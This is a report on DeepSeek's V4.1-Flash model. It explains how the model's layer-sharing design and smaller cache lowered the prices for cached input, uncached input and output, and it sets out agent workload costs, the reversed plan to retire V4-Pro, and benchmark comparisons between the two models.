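V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice the 284 billion of V4-Flash, the model it replaced. It also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which a server can keep in ordinary memory. But it uses only 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, while V4-Flash used 13 billion for both. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, describes how the design affects each part of the work that customers pay for.

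Uncached input became cheaper to process because most of it passes through only half of the model. In V4-Flash, every layer computed keys and values from its own input, so each prompt token had to go through all the layers. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and the upper 20 get most of their keys and values directly from the output of layer 20. The server can therefore stop halfway for most of the prompt. Only the last 128 tokens go through the upper half, because each layer also keeps its own detailed record of the most recent text. If n is the number of new tokens, the work is roughly:

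with the new design: 20 × n + 20 × 128 layer passes

with all 40 layers: 40 × n layer passes

The new design needs 54 per cent of the full work when an agent's tool returns 1,500 new tokens, and just under 51 per cent for a 10,000-token document. It saves nothing when a request adds only 128 tokens.

Cached input became cheaper mainly because the stored copies are smaller. V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that grows with the text, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed. Only four layers create these entries, and 34 others reuse them. The remaining two layers look only at recent text. DeepSeek also stores most of the numbers in four bits. The figure of 890 bytes follows from the model's settings:

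- An entry has 512 four-bit numbers, which take up 256 bytes, and 32 bytes of scaling factors.
- The index that the model uses to find the entry adds 68 bytes, for a total of 356.
- Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token. That makes 2.5 entries per token, or 890 bytes.

At the end of the 50-step coding job from the first section, the conversation is about 120,000 tokens long. These entries would take up about 107 megabytes, compared with roughly 430 on V4-Flash.

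The saving on disk is larger because DeepSeek no longer keeps the detailed record of recent text there. That record took up nearly half of V4's disk cache, although customers rarely needed it for more than a few minutes. DeepSeek now holds it briefly in a tenth of each machine's ordinary memory. Removing the record roughly halves the disk cache, and shrinking the rest to a quarter leaves about an eighth of the original size.

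If a customer returns after the record is gone, the server reprocesses the last 128 tokens to rebuild it. Rebuilding it exactly would take up to 5,120 tokens, because each of the 40 layers depends on the one below. Using only 128 gives slightly different numbers, but DeepSeek found that this barely affected the answers. The rest of the cache stays on disk for at least 72 hours, so a customer who comes back the next day can still get the cached price.

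The smaller cache also helps with output, because each conversation takes up less of the chip's fast memory and a server can write answers for more customers at once. Long conversations also slow the model down less, since going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context adds only a quarter to the computation for each output token. But each output token uses 23 per cent more parameters than on V4-Flash, and the larger model leaves less memory for customers' caches.

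The price cuts were largest where the design saves most:

| Charge | Main change from V4-Flash | Price change from August, in yuan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cached input | An eighth of the disk space | −60% |
| Uncached input | 38% fewer active parameters | −33% |
| Output | A quarter of the fast memory for context, but 23% more active parameters | −11% |

This pattern supports DeepSeek's explanation, but the company has not published how much money it spends on serving the model. Its reported API margin was 82.9 per cent before the August increase, so it could also have afforded to cut prices without a new design. Competition from cheap models such as Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash is another possible reason for the cut.

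Smaller hosts will find these savings harder to copy. V4.1-Flash has open weights under the same MIT licence as V4, but Yotta Labs (2026), which sells access to AI models, says that in practice it needs an eight-chip server, compared with two chips for V4-Flash. DeepSeek invited organisations with 2,000 chips and a storage cluster to contact it about large deployments.

### Prices in July, August and September

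The table shows prices in yuan per million tokens. The September prices are from IT Home's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026; roughly, "DeepSeek will keep offering V4-Pro through its API"). The Flash rows give V4-Flash prices for July and August and V4.1-Flash prices for September.

| | July | August, off-peak | August, peak | September, off-peak | September, peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
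| Flash, cached input | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Flash, uncached input | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Flash, output | 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| V4-Pro, cached input | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| V4-Pro, uncached input | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| V4-Pro, output | 6 | 13.5 | 27 | 13.5 | 27 |

Off-peak, both input prices for the Flash model returned to their July levels, but output still cost twice as much. At peak hours, input cost twice as much as in July and output four times as much. Customers who paid in dollars did slightly worse because DeepSeek again used a different exchange rate. Their off-peak input prices were about 7 per cent above July's, at $0.003 and $0.15 instead of $0.0028 and $0.14.

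Developers who moved from V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash paid off-peak prices that were lower than V4-Pro's July prices by 20 per cent for cached input, 67 per cent for uncached input and 33 per cent for output. At peak hours, cached input cost 60 per cent more than V4-Pro's July price and output cost 33 per cent more, while uncached input was still cheaper.

DeepSeek also changed the ratios between its prices. Output on V4.1-Flash cost four times as much as uncached input, up from three times in August. Cached input went back to a fiftieth of the uncached price, as on V4-Flash in July.

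### What agents cost on the new model

The agent workload from the earlier sections (90 million cached, 10 million uncached and 2 million output tokens) costs $2.97 off-peak and $5.94 during peak hours on V4.1-Flash, if the new model uses the same number of tokens.

| Model | July | August, off-peak | August, peak | September, off-peak | September, peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4-Flash, then V4.1-Flash | $2.21 | $4.15 | $8.30 | $2.97 | $5.94 |
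| V4-Pro | $6.42 | $12.54 | $25.08 | $12.54 | $25.08 |

The September cut lowered a V4-Flash customer's bill by 28 per cent. A customer with constant traffic all week paid $3.59 on average, down from $5.01 in August. Even off-peak, the workload still cost a third more than in July, and output accounts for 64 of the 76 extra cents.

V4.1-Flash was also cheaper than OpenAI's Luna ($6.20) for this workload at any hour, while V4-Flash had been cheaper only off-peak in August.

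Whether former V4-Pro customers pay less than they did in July depends on the time of day and how many tokens the new model uses. Off-peak, V4.1-Flash could use twice as many tokens of every kind and still cost less than V4-Pro did in July. At peak hours, 8 per cent more tokens would cancel out the saving. Heavy caching can also cancel it out, as in the 50-step coding job, which costs 7.8 cents on V4.1-Flash at peak hours and cost 7.5 cents on V4-Pro in July. Developers can influence the number of tokens by setting the new model's reasoning effort anywhere from 1 to 100.

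Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, compared the cost of rereading a 500,000-token context 100 times. Counting only cached input, he put the cost at 15 cents on V4.1-Flash off-peak, compared with $25 on Claude Opus 5, $20 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $15 on Kimi K3. The gap is narrower for uncached input and output. His price table also includes models with lower prices than V4.1-Flash for both, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash at $0.10 and $0.30.

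### The plan to withdraw V4-Pro

On 9 September, the day before it released V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek said it would send all V4-Pro requests to the new model from its release until V4.1-Pro came out (Yang, 2026, *DeepSeek：将于明日发布 V4.1 Flash 模型，各项指标全面超越 V4 Pro*, roughly "DeepSeek to release V4.1-Flash tomorrow"). V4-Pro customers would have had about a day to prepare.

On 10 September DeepSeek postponed the switch to noon on 14 September. It told API customers in an email that V4.1-Flash had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics", including cost and speed, and asked them to report any problems they found when comparing the two models. A user posted the email on Hacker News as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*. ifeng reported that customers who did not accept the new billing could stop using the service and ask for a refund.

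Developers objected to DeepSeek making the decision for them, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek发V4.1-Flash取代V4-Pro 价格下调* (2026; roughly, "DeepSeek replaces V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash and lowers prices"). On the evening of 11 September, DeepSeek said it would keep V4-Pro available after 14 September in response to users' needs. Billing would stay the same, and DeepSeek would announce any change separately, TMTPost reported.

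The switch would have cut the cost of the agent workload by 76 per cent, so these users were not objecting to the price. A company that has tested its product on one model can't assume that another will follow instructions the same way, and four days is little time to check. After the reversal, customers could still get the lower price by changing the model name in their requests.

V4-Flash customers did not get this choice. DeepSeek withdrew the model on 10 September and temporarily redirected requests that used the old name. Customers could still get V4-Flash from other hosts.

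In August, V4-Pro cost three times as much as DeepSeek's smaller model for cached input, uncached input and output. It now costs 7.5 times as much as the current smaller model, V4.1-Flash, for cached input, 4.5 times as much for uncached input and 3.4 times as much for output. The wider price gap gives customers a strong reason to leave V4-Pro, which DeepSeek had wanted to withdraw and which needs three times as many active parameters to generate each token.

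The withdrawn plan has continued to cause confusion. In November, DeepSeek's English announcement of V4.1-Flash still gave 14 September as the date of the switch.

### Whether V4.1-Flash matches V4-Pro

DeepSeek's own results do not support its claim that V4.1-Flash is better in every respect. AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, a converted copy of the model, reproduces the scores DeepSeek published. The table shows some of them.

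| Test | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 62.7 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (difficult command-line work) | 12.4 | 31.2 |
| AutomationBench (automating office tasks) | 43.2 | 54.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions without tools | 42.7 | 39.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.4 | 90.9 |
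| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions), base models | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| LongBench-V2 (questions about long documents), base models | 51.5 | 45.2 |

V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on all 12 agent tests for which DeepSeek gave both models' scores, but V4-Pro did better on science and expert questions when the models answered without tools. V4-Pro also led on 12 of 16 tests of the base models, the versions before the final stages of training. The widest gap was on short factual questions, probably because V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters can hold more facts.

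An agent that can look things up may not need that knowledge, and on Humanity's Last Exam V4.1-Flash overtook V4-Pro once both had tools. But a company that used V4-Pro to answer factual questions without looking anything up had good reason to object to the switch. The scores for the finished V4.1-Flash come from runs at maximum reasoning effort, so customers who choose a lower setting to save money may get worse results. Its DeepSWE score also varied with the software used to run it, from 65.5 in OpenCode to 74.2 in the test's own agent program.

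There is little independent evidence on the two models. Early outside tests supplied to VentureBeat, the technology site Franzen writes for, suggested that V4.1-Flash performs well for its price but doesn't clearly lead in intelligence. These results concern how V4.1-Flash ranks among the leading models, so they don't settle whether V4-Pro's customers would have lost anything.

### From October to December

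On 17 October DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash without changing its name or price per token. According to Yotta Labs, the new version scored 77.0 on DeepSWE, up from 74.2, and 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 31.2. It also wrote shorter answers, which lowers the bill. If output fell by a tenth, for example, the agent workload would cost 4 per cent less.

Two days after the update, Yotta Labs listed the September prices for V4.1-Flash and the August peak prices for V4-Pro. DeepSeek is not known to have changed either set of prices since, except to make public holidays off-peak. It was still serving V4-Pro through OpenRouter in late November.

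On 7 November DeepSeek's service had its second brief interruption in a week, which Kuai Keji partly attributed to a large rise in use. The site also reported signs that DeepSeek was testing V4.1-Pro on some customers without announcing it. The developer of LobeHub, an agent program, ran his own set of 50 tasks on the model DeepSeek was supplying as V4-Pro. It passed 32, compared with 24 for the August version. The two did about equally well when one success in several attempts was enough, but the newer model more often completed a task three times in a row.

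The test suggests that DeepSeek had changed the model behind the name, but it can't show that the replacement was V4.1-Pro. Kuai Keji repeated hopes that V4.1-Pro would be released within a week. In late November, DeepSeek still had not listed V4.1-Pro among its releases or published a price for it. DeepSeek released its software for Ascend chips on 1 December and ran V4.1-Flash on them.
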